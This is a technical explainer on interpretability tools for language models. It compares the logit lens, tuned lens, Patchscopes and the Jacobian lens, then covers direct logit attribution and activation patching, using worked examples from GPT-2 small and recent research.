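Common tokens do not top the list in every model. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) sorted top tokens by how often they occur in Wikipedia. With the plain logit lens, most top tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent, and common tokens received far less probability there than in the final layer. The team thinks the most likely reason is that there are tens of thousands of less frequent tokens, so a poor readout will usually land on one of them.

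The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, gave the opposite result. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top tokens at the first layer with the tuned lens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions.

The two findings are compatible because the models differ and because a common token can have a misleadingly good median rank without often ranking first. Both findings are reasons to distrust an early-layer rank taken by itself. A simple safeguard is to check the same token's rank on unrelated prompts. If "Mary" ranks 40th at layer 2 whatever the text, its rank of 40 in the example is not evidence that the prompt made "Mary" more likely.

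The effect of fixed terms is easier to remove from the logit difference. The terms for "Mary" and "John" may differ, but the difference between them is constant, so it cancels whenever we compare the logit difference between two layers or between the clean and corrupted prompts.

### What agreement with another readout proves

One way to check the logit lens is to compare its results with another method's. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, which studies whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. They used 8,864 reasoning steps from three models and seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and in their main analysis they counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. They compared these yes-or-no classifications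 with those from Patchscopes, a method that inserts a vector into a separate prompt and has the model express the vector's content in words.

The verdicts matched on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the final layer. In nearly all the disagreements, the logit lens missed an answer that the other method detected. The lens alone detected the answer on 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at the final layer. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative, missing some commitments but rarely detecting one that isn't there.

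The middle-layer figures don't fully support that conclusion. Patchscopes alone detected the answer on 24.4% of steps. The lens agreed with Patchscopes on the other 75.6% and never detected an answer that Patchscopes missed, but a broken readout that *never* detected the answer could produce the same figures. The lens may well have detected almost no answers at middle depth. In one of the paper's models, Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the final 13% of layers in 12 of 14 configurations. To tell whether the lens was conservative or simply failing to detect answers, one would need to know how often both methods detected the answer.

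The two methods probably disagree at the final layer because they measure different things. At that layer the lens returns the model's output, so it can't be wrong about what the model will output next. But at the end of a reasoning step, the next token is usually the start of another sentence, even if the model could already give the answer if asked.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum value of 16 in one step and stated it in the next. The answer's probability was 0.00 at the step that derived it and 1.00 at the step that stated it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the lens may capture commitment to the answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

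They also compared the logit lens with tuned lenses and found agreement of at least 99.2% in four combinations of model and benchmark. The tuned lens is not a fully independent check, because both lenses read the same vector through the same unembedding and so can miss concepts that span several tokens. The comparison also covered only one yes-or-no question. When Gupta and colleagues examined which tokens come first in early layers, the two kinds of lens gave opposite results.

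Agreement makes it less likely that a result is a quirk of one tool, to the extent that the tools fail for different reasons. However high it is, it can't show that the model uses what both tools detect. For that, Li and colleagues intervened on the stream. With $\hat d$ as the answer token's direction in the unembedding, scaled to length one, they replaced the vector at one layer with:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

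They then checked whether the model's answer switched between right and wrong. The largest effect was in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on planning puzzles, where its answer switched for 11 of 20 problems (55%). On difficult science questions, no model's answers switched more than 10% of the time.

The larger figures need some caution because Li and colleagues tried $\alpha$ at 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported the strength that changed the answer's probability most. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the answer direction. At $\alpha = 10$, the vector's component along that direction is reversed and nine times its original size. On one puzzle, the output at that strength collapsed into repetitions of "ump", a fragment of the puzzle's made-up words.

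## Later lenses that correct the logit lens

The logit lens gives misleading results for layers whose coordinates differ from the final layer's, and it leaves out what later layers usually add. Since 2023, researchers have corrected for this by training a translator for each layer, having the model describe a layer's vector in words, or calculating what the later layers usually do with that vector. The corrected lenses don't all estimate the same thing, which explains much of the disagreement about how well they work.

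### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues chose training. For each layer $\ell$, they fitted a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$, and applied both before the usual readout:

$$\text{tuned lens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix can rotate and rescale the coordinates, and the constant can stand in for what later layers add on every prompt. Together they have about 590,000 trained parameters per layer in GPT-2 small. Training them doesn't change the model's own weights.

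The training target is the model's final output, not the word that actually comes next in the text. The loss is the KL divergence between that output and the readout, averaged over ordinary text:

$$\mathcal{L}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{tuned lens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

The resulting predictions had much lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the logit lens's and were closer to the final output. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relied on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions in the stream that most influenced the lens, then deleted those directions from the model's activations. These directions also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output.

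That is good evidence that the lens uses relevant information, but its loss is a problem for studying intermediate steps. If a vector in the middle of the network represents "spider" and the model will later output "eight", the loss is lower when the lens already gives "eight" at this layer, even though no component has computed it yet.

### Patchscopes

Patchscopes, introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to describe its internal vectors in words. The analyst runs a first prompt and saves one vector, say from the word "webs" in a sentence about an animal that spins them. A second prompt gives a pattern of descriptions, such as "France: a country in Europe. Mozart: an Austrian composer. x:". While the model processes the "x", the analyst replaces its vector at a chosen layer with the saved one. The model then continues the text, and if it writes "an animal with eight legs", the saved vector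 presumably contained information about spiders.

The logit lens is a special case that puts the vector back into its own prompt at the last layer. Inserting the vector at an earlier layer of a different prompt lets the model answer in several words, so the method can express concepts that have no token of their own.

However, the layers after the insertion keep computing, so they might derive "spider" from a vector that represented only web-spinning. The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the vector already represented "spider". In the comparison by Li and colleagues, some of the answers that Patchscopes detected and the logit lens missed may likewise have emerged only after the insertion. The second prompt can also influence the description, and each vector requires another run of the model.

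### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Like the tuned lens, it has one matrix per layer, but its matrices come from derivatives rather than training.

Imagine nudging the vector at one layer and position. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions too. For a small enough nudge, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Entry $(i,j)$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final vector changes with coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. The lens uses the average of these matrices:

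$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $t$ is the position of the nudge, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like that used in pretraining. Reading a vector then takes one more multiplication than the logit lens:

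$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this lens is the same as the logit lens. Computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass (the calculation that yields gradients) per coordinate of the residual stream for every sequence. GPT-2 small therefore needs 768 passes per sequence, though each pass covers all layers. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports that the computation takes about 11 hours on a laptop for 100 prompts with an 800-million-parameter model.

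The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes a concept's general effect with its use in that prompt. For example, strengthening the spider direction should make "eight" more likely in a question about legs and "insects" more likely in a question about diet. Over many unrelated texts, these particular uses should average out, leaving the direction's tendency to make the model output "spider" at some point.

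A trained matrix would sometimes match the average derivative. Gurnee and colleagues cite Stein's lemma, which implies that if a function depends only on one normally distributed vector, its average derivative equals the slope of the best linear fit. But activations aren't normally distributed, and the final vector also depends on the rest of the prompt. If texts about spiders often mention legs, a fitted map can pick up this correlation and turn "spider" into "eight", whereas the derivative holds the rest of the prompt fixed. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* makes the point differently, arguing that an infinitesimal nudge is too small to set off further computation, so the Jacobian mainly reflects what is already in the vector.

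Future positions matter because a model often retrieves a concept long before the concept is useful for predicting the next token, as with "basketball" at the token "Jordan". A derivative that covered only the current position would leave out the effect of the attention heads that carry the concept to later positions.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that averaging over positions filters for slowly changing signals, so the lens favours features that persist across many tokens and affect the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the derivatives are largest at the same position and at a few special positions, and proposes discarding the weakest pairs of positions as noise.

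*Silent Alarm* (2026) describes the J-lens readout as content that the model *could* put into words if the occasion arose. A high-ranking token is therefore not a prediction of the next word.

### The spider example

Answering "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" takes two steps, and the intermediate word, "spider", appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, gave a Qwen model this question, the top entry in the J-lens was "spiders".

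*J-Space* (2026) compares the lenses on a similar prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. At first, the logit lens gave ordinary continuations such as "been", "not" and "a". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24. Body parts such as "legs" and "claws" then replaced it.

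To test whether the model uses such a word, Gurnee and colleagues used the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, which give one direction in the stream for each token. They took the directions for "spider" and "ant", measured how much of each the vector contained, and exchanged the two amounts. With $V$ as the matrix of the two directions and $V^\dagger$ as its pseudoinverse, the new vector is:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^\dagger h$$

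where $\sigma$ swaps the two entries of $c$. If the vector contained 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" (invented numbers), it would now contain 1 and 5, and everything outside those two directions would stay the same. On "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 two-step factual prompts, such swaps produced the new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers did. This suggests that the intermediate concept is a separate step, and that the swaps don't just change the answer directly, as they could if the spider direction already contained a little of "8".

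An arithmetic test gives some support that doesn't depend on the lens's own directions. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the J-lens on Opus 4.5 listed 21 first at about 71% of the network's depth, 42 a little later, and 49 near the end. Gurnee and colleagues then built replacement vectors from average activations. Replacing 21 changed the answer at about 71% depth, and replacing 42 did so at about 79%.

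### How the lenses compared

For their main comparison, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a known concept that does not appear in the prompt and is not the next token. The sets covered two-step facts, word associations, multilingual prompts, the order of arithmetic operations, planned rhymes and typos. Each concept was a single token.

They applied each lens at one chosen position per prompt and counted a concept as recovered if it reached the top $k$ tokens at any layer. They then plotted the recovery rate against $\log k$ and scaled the area under the curve so a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

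The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break. For example, on one two-step prompt, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens gave "red", the final answer, from 38% depth onward.

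On the two-step facts, deleting a concept's J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as deleting its direction in either of the other lenses. Some of that advantage is expected, since J-lens directions are chosen for their effect on the output. J-lens directions also did better in all three model sizes on the swap test, which is more demanding because the output must change to one particular answer.

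The ranking reverses for predicting the next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst through most of the network, where it was further from the model's output than even the uncorrected logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature of the method.

They also found that much of the tuned lens's success at prediction in early layers had little to do with the prompt. In the first third of the network, its directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the logit lens's. When they removed the constant $b_\ell$, the two readouts became almost identical. At those depths, the tuned lens was mostly adding a fixed correction that made its output look more like typical text.

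This is a fair test of whether a lens can find unspoken concepts, though Anthropic designed both the prompts and the winning method, and ran the comparison on its own models. The test does not measure false positives. At $k=10$, a lens that listed "spider" with nine irrelevant words would score as well as one that listed it with nine related words.

The J-lens also gives noisy readouts in the first third of the network, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain little that the model could put into words or the lens fails to decode what is there. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the logit lens to repeat a J-lens study of the model Minerva-7B and found that the two lenses disagreed mostly in the first third. It notes that the number of disagreements alone doesn't show which lens was right.

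*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a version of the J-lens that changes how the backward pass calculates gradients. The paper reports that this makes readouts from early layers more coherent, and that the advantage grows with model size. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe another version that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately in each, since one average may not suit every kind of vector.

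### An outside review

Anthropic shared a draft with an outside researcher in advance and asked for a public review. The reviewer accepts the main claims and reports replicating the core ones on Qwen 3.6 27B with two junior researchers. They fitted the lens on only 25 sequences, which seems to be enough. In Anthropic's own tests, 10 were enough to beat the other two lenses.

The replication had mixed results. The multilingual and typo experiments worked. The word-association experiment scored poorly, but the test accepted only one word where several were reasonable, so the reviewer counted it as a success after inspecting examples. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, possibly because of mistakes in the set-up or because Qwen is a weaker model.

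The two-step facts are the most awkward case, since they include the spider example. At first the swaps seemed to work on Qwen, but swapping the answer turned out to work better than swapping the intermediate. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be related in a simple way. If so, the Qwen result neither refutes nor reproduces the Claude result.

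The review also finds that versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token only mildly outperform the logit lens in Anthropic's tests, and attributes most of the J-lens's gain to future tokens. The tests may understate the benefit of correcting the coordinates, because they count a concept found at any layer, so finding it earlier doesn't raise a lens's score. Anthropic's team reports that even the single-token version looked better in earlier layers.

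The reviewer expects that in everyday use the J-lens will miss some concepts and produce many false positives, and recommends using it more to generate hypotheses than to confirm them.

### The failed test on GPT-2

The forum post that measured the effect of common tokens in GPT-2 small was mainly a test of the J-lens. On GPT-2 small, the logit lens ranked the model's own top next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers tested. The logit lens's median ranks were between 1 and 43, while the J-lens's were in the thousands at early layers. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the post counts the J-lens as better at 1 of 23 layers, where the two ranks were 220 and 221.

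The code appears sound. It reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced $J_\ell$, and its derivatives agreed to within about one part in a million with the measured effects of small changes.

But recovering the next token was the J-lens's worst task in Anthropic's comparison, so this part of the result agrees with the paper. The post's second measure is harder to dismiss. It used the probability each lens gave to the tokens one to five positions further on, which should suit a method that includes future positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens gave those tokens probabilities several thousand times lower than the logit lens did. On GPT-2 medium, the gap widened with distance.

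Even so, the upcoming tokens in ordinary text are mostly function words and punctuation. A lens can correctly rank "spider" first and still give "the" a negligible probability. Neither measure tested whether the J-lens could find a concept that the model had computed but not output, and models this small may compute few such concepts in a single pass.

Refitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of the original 30 changed little, so the small sample is not a convincing explanation for its poor results. Skipping the first 32 positions of each sequence, where activations can be extreme, improved its average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind the logit lens.

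*Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* found the same weakness in next-token prediction on GPT-2 medium. It attributes the weakness partly to a few directions in $J_\ell$ that had about ten times the gain of the path that simply carries the stream forward, and that gave too much weight to punctuation and grammatical words. It proposes replacing $J_\ell$ with $J_\ell + \lambda I$. As $\lambda$ grows, the readout approaches the logit lens, so the gap closes as expected. At layer 12, however, the adjusted lens scored slightly higher than the logit lens (0.294 against 0.275). This suggests that the Jacobian contains some useful information even here, though the analysis used one metric and sometimes as few as 32 samples.

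The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so the J-lens has less to correct. The failed test contradicts the idea that the J-lens automatically improves on the logit lens in any transformer, but not the finding that it reveals unspoken concepts in Claude. Challenging that finding would require prompts with intermediate steps that GPT-2 has been shown to compute.

### Choosing a lens

The choice of lens depends first on whether the investigation concerns the next token or something the model represents along the way. The logit lens is the sensible default for studying how GPT-2 small chooses between "Mary" and "John", because both names are candidates for the next token and the lens needs no fitting. If a tuned lens exists for the model, it is worth using to predict the output from earlier layers, but it does not reliably show when the model computed that output.

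For unspoken steps in a larger, recent model, I would start with the J-lens in the middle layers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38% to 92% of the network's depth, though other models may differ. In the later part of that range, the logit lens is a second check that takes little compute. In the last few layers, all the lenses converge on the next token, so the simplest one is enough. In the first third of the network, no readout deserves much trust unless an intervention supports it.

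The J-lens can also decode the difference between paired prompts. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that contained some kind of uncertainty with prompts that didn't. The prompts did not name the uncertainty. Decoding the difference gave "ambiguous" and "ambiguity" for ambiguity, and "cannot" and "unable" for missing information.

Concepts longer than one token need another method. For "photosynthesis", the J-lens shows at best the fragment "phot". Patchscopes can produce the whole word or a description, but it may add something that was not in the vector. Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" from average activations just before each of about 12,700 common words. It can list "photosynthesis" in full, but it sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

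Before relying on any lens, an analyst should test it on the model in question, using a few prompts that the model answers correctly and whose intermediate steps are known. If the lens never shows "spider" on a prompt about the animal that spins webs, then its failure to show a concept on a new prompt is very weak evidence that the model isn't using that concept.

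## Dividing the output score among model components

The logit lens shows at which layer "Mary" overtakes "John", but not which components are responsible. Direct logit attribution divides the final logit difference among the components. It takes one run of the model and needs neither training nor a second prompt.

### Deriving the score

Let $x$ be the final vector at the last position, the sum of the component outputs $c_k$, with mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the final normalization's learned scale and shift, and $u$ for a token's vector in the unembedding, the logit difference is:

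$$\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}} = \Big(\gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar x}{\sigma} + \beta\Big)\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Apart from the division by $\sigma$, these steps are all linear or constant, so they can be moved from the vector to the direction. Let $d$ be $\gamma \odot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$ with its own mean subtracted. Then:

$$\ell_{\text{Mary}} - \ell_{\text{John}} = \sum_k \frac{c_k \cdot d}{\sigma} + \beta\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

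Each term of the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. The equation is exact because $\sigma$ is the value from this run. A term only approximates how much the logit difference would fall without that component, because removing the component would also change $\sigma$.

Here is an example with invented numbers, a scale of 3 and no bias term:

| Component | Projection $c_k \cdot d$ | Contribution | Factor on the odds |
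|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 6.3 | 2.1 | 8.2 |
| Head B | −2.4 | −0.8 | 0.45 |
| MLP | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Embedding | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 5.4 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

Contributions in logits add, so their effects on the odds of "Mary" against "John" multiply. Head A contributes more than the total, which is common when other components have contributions of the opposite sign. This makes percentages of the total confusing, so it is better to report contributions in logits.

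The bias term is easy to forget. According to the TransformerLens tutorial, GPT-2 small's final bias favours "John" over "Mary" by about 1 logit whatever the prompt. On the tutorial's two sentences with these names, the logit difference is 3.34 when "Mary" is right and 3.20 when "John" is. Without the bias, the components contribute about 4.3 and 2.2 respectively. The tutorial uses every sentence twice, with each name as the right answer once, so the bias cancels in the average.

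Adding up all the terms is a good test of the code. In the tutorial, the total and the model's own logit difference are both 3.552. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, did the same with two recent models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and found an average discrepancy of less than 0.05. These models use a simpler normalization that neither subtracts a mean nor adds a shift. Gao and Gao treat the match as a check on the arithmetic. It can't show more than that, because the terms would add up whether or not any of them were meaningful.

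If there is no natural distractor, one can instead subtract the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) does. A component that raises every logit equally then scores zero.

### From layers to heads

The tutorial applies the method to eight sentences built from four templates. The logit difference averages 3.55 and ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. The tutorial numbers layers and heads from zero, so L9H9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

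Dividing the score by layer is the first step because it gives only 25 numbers: one for each of the twelve attention layers and twelve MLPs, and one for the embedding. The running total stays near zero until layer 7, and almost all of the final difference comes from attention in layer 9. Attention in layers 10 and 11 reduces the difference, and the MLPs add little directly. This fits a task that consists mostly of moving a name from one place to another.

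Splitting the attention layers into heads shows that a few of the 144 heads account for most of this. L9H9 contributes 2.99 on average, and L9H6 also pushes strongly toward the right name, while L10H7 and L11H10 push against it. According to the tutorial, L10H7 multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong name by seven, which is a contribution of about −1.9 logits.

Wang and colleagues had already found these four heads, as well as L10H0 among the positive heads, using a different method. They replaced each head's output with the one it produces for a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only along paths to the logits that avoid other heads. Those paths include later MLPs, which direct logit attribution leaves out, so the two methods could have given different results.

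McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that it mainly suppresses words that earlier layers already predict and that have appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict another "love", and L10H7 lowers its score, which helps "war". In the name task, the copying heads predict "Mary", which is the right answer but also a name already in the sentence, so L10H7 lowers its score too. Most of the head's effect on the model's loss was direct, so direct logit attribution describes it well.

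L10H7's negative score is therefore partly a response to L9H9's positive one, so the scores can't be treated as independent. In the tutorial, switching off L9H9 at the last position lowers the logit difference to 2.92, rather than the 0.57 expected from subtracting L9H9's score, because later heads compensate.

### From heads to source tokens

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its score divides further. With the notation used earlier for attention, and leaving out bias terms, position $j$ contributes:

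$$\frac{a_j\,(x_j W_{OV})\cdot d}{\sigma}$$

A position scores highly only if the head attends to it and what the head copies from there points toward "Mary" rather than "John". An MLP's contribution can be divided similarly among its neurons, each contributing its activation times the projection of its fixed output vector onto that same direction.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) splits heads by source token in this way, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does the same but ignores normalization. Leaving out $\sigma$ doesn't change the ranking of components within one prompt. But $\sigma$ ranged from 16.4 to 19.6 across the eight sentences in the TransformerLens tutorial, so comparisons between prompts could be off by nearly a fifth.

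Nearly all of L9H9's score probably comes from the position of "Mary". The tutorial's attention patterns show that the strongest positive and negative heads both attend to that position, so the same source position can have a large positive score in one head and a large negative score in another. Wang and colleagues found a correlation above 0.81 between how much a copying head attended to a name and how strongly its output pointed toward that name.

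But in a late layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other tokens. Ferrando and colleagues, in their work on how transformers use context, illustrate this with two positions that contribute 10 and 4 logits to the next word, "time". If the word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, it contributes 5 + 1 = 6 logits, regardless of where it appears in the text. Their method estimates this mixing at each layer and traces the contributions back to the input tokens. When the grammatical evidence was far from the predicted word, this method matched it better than the uncorrected split did.

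Wang and colleagues checked the copying heads more directly. They took the stream at a name's position just after the first MLP, before much mixing could have happened, and passed it through each head's $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding. The name alone was enough for these heads to copy, since it was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for all three copying heads, compared with under 20% for an average head.

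### Letting the scale change

How much does it matter that the method holds $\sigma$ fixed? Let $L$ be the logit difference without the bias term, $A$ a component's attribution, and $r$ the scale with the component divided by the scale without it. After removing the component from the final vector, the difference is $r(L - A)$, so the component's actual direct effect is:

$$L - r(L - A) = A - (r - 1)(L - A)$$

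The last term is the error from fixing the scale. When the tutorial removed L9H9, $r$ averaged 1.04, though this includes the resulting changes in later heads. With $L = 3.55$ and $A = 2.99$, the error is about 0.02 logits, which is negligible. A head with an attribution of zero and the same $r$ would have an error of 0.14 logits.

Baroni and colleagues, who found the 49% average discrepancy for single-token logits, also tested a control, a copy of GPT-2 small with ordinary extra training. Its discrepancy was 58%, so removing normalization, rather than the retraining, brought the discrepancy to zero.

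Anyone can repeat their comparison of frozen and recomputed $\sigma$ on their own prompts, using the logit difference. No layer has to run again.

The check matters most for components that act mainly through the scale. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP that have large output weights but barely affect any particular logit. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and these neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. Their output makes the final vector longer, so $\sigma$ grows and all the other contributions shrink. In the formula above, $A$ is close to zero and the whole effect is $-(r-1)L$.

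To detect such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in loss twice, once with $\sigma$ frozen and once with it free to vary. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six of the suspected neurons, and in some cases only a small fraction of the effect remained when $\sigma$ was frozen. Baroni and colleagues later found that ablating three neurons of this type in GPT-2 medium raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalization.

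Because these neurons scale both names' scores alike, they hardly affect which name scores higher, but they do affect by how much. Someone who relied on direct logit attribution to investigate why the model is so confident, or not confident enough, would miss these neurons entirely.

### Heads that tell other heads where to look

The formula for a source position takes the attention weight $a_j$ as given. It measures how much L9H9 contributes to the output score by copying "Mary", but it does not explain why L9H9 attended to "Mary" instead of "John".

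In GPT-2 small, four heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) are largely responsible for steering the copying heads away from "John". Wang and colleagues found that at the final "to" these four heads place an average attention weight of 0.51 on the second "John", and that their output changes the copying heads' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. Unlike the heads that detect the repeated name, they write to the last position, so their output is part of the final sum. But that output can steer L9H9 away from "John" without pointing toward either name, so its projection on $d$ can be near zero.

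In the TransformerLens tutorial, heads L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10 and the earlier heads L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9 did not stand out in the attributions. All six stood out when the tutorial swapped activations between paired prompts. A near-zero attribution therefore doesn't justify discarding a head, and swapping activations can reveal heads with low attributions that still matter.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried to recover such heads without swapping. Their method starts with direct logit attribution and passes each component's credit back to the components that supplied its inputs, including the inputs that set its attention weights. Across 100 sentences of the name task, the steering heads had a median rank of 1 among the heads feeding the copying heads' queries. This ranking agrees well with the known circuit, but the method describes contributions in a normal run and does not test what would happen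 without them.

Newer models also have components that help determine the answer but add little to its score directly. Gao and Gao studied how Qwen3-4B learns arbitrary labels for sentences from examples in the prompt. On prompts with twelve examples, the correct label led by 0.68 logits. Attention in layers 30–35 contributed 0.66 of this, and attention in layers 21–29 only 0.14. Yet heads in layers 21–29 look up the correct label, and many heads in layers 30–35 pass on the result. When they replaced the outputs of twenty lookup heads with those from a prompt containing a sentence of the opposite class, they reproduced 60% of the difference between the two prompts.

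Attribution was also much less concentrated there than in GPT-2 small. No single head contributed more than 0.2 logits, and fourteen heads together accounted for half of the direct change between such paired prompts. An analyst may therefore not find an equivalent of L9H9 in a larger model.

### Large scores that cancel

A high score can also mislead, because direct logit attribution projects a component's output as though it stayed in the residual stream until the end, when a later component may have removed it. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model trained on web text and Python code.

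Janiak and colleagues tracked how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the residual stream $a$ at each later point, using the ratio $a\cdot b/\lVert b\rVert^2$. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the next layer and then fell to 0.12 after attention in layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of L0H2's output. When the researchers kept L0H2's output out of the inputs these heads copy from, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to L0H2 and not writing the opposite vector by coincidence.

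Suppose, using invented numbers, that L0H2 scores +2.0 for some token and the erasing heads together score −1.8. A chart of attributions would show large contributions for and against the token, although the net effect is only +0.2 and both scores could be unrelated to the prompt. In the real model, the two scores had a correlation of −0.70 across positions in 30 texts.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote prompts to exploit this. For "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom" over "top", and attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit. To test whether the head had used the sentence, they gave it 300 unrelated texts instead and changed nothing else. L0H2's score for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed. Other high-scoring heads' scores changed severely in the same test, as expected for heads that use the prompt.

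This evidence comes from one head in one small model, so it doesn't show how common erasure is. Chen, Plaat and van Stein found a related pattern in GPT-2 small, where first-layer components received high credit both on name-task sentences and on control sentences with three different names. But the heads in the known circuit received credit much less often on the controls.

L9H9 and L10H7 also have large scores of opposite sign, and L10H7 partly cancels what L9H9 wrote. But unlike in the cupboard example, L9H9's score tracks the right answer. The tutorial's average includes each pair of names with both possible answers, so a head that always favoured "Mary" over "John" would score +1 on one sentence and −1 on the other, averaging zero, whereas L9H9 averages 2.99.

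## Swapping activations between paired prompts

Activation patching can find heads that direct logit attribution misses, such as those that detect the repeated "John". The method is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

Take "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" as the clean prompt, and the version in which Mary does the giving as the corrupted one. The basic procedure has three runs:

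1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored clean value. Everything downstream then recomputes.

The analyst repeats the third run for each activation of interest. The logit difference is always Mary's logit minus John's, so it is positive on the clean prompt and negative on the corrupted one. With invented values of 3.0 for the clean run, −2.5 for the corrupted run and 1.7 for the patched run, the normalized score is:

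$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.7 - (-2.5)}{3.0 - (-2.5)} = \frac{4.2}{5.5} \approx 76\%$$

A score of 0% means the swap had no effect, and 100% means it restored the clean result. Scores can be negative or exceed 100%. A swap that restored 40% would leave the logit difference at −0.3, so "John" would still have the higher logit even though the activation clearly affects the output.

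Two swaps have known results, so they are good tests of the code. Tokens cannot attend to later positions, so swapping anything before the second name must change nothing. Swapping the residual stream at *every* position of one layer must reproduce the clean output exactly. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* for models in which each layer's only input is the previous layer's output.

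### Why listing differences is not enough

An activation can differ between the two prompts without affecting the output, so listing the activations that differ most can't replace the third run, even though it would take less compute.

In the example, "gave", "a" and "drink" come after the changed name and can attend to it, so their activations can differ too. In the TransformerLens tutorial, swapping activations on similar sentences had little effect except at the second name and the final "to".

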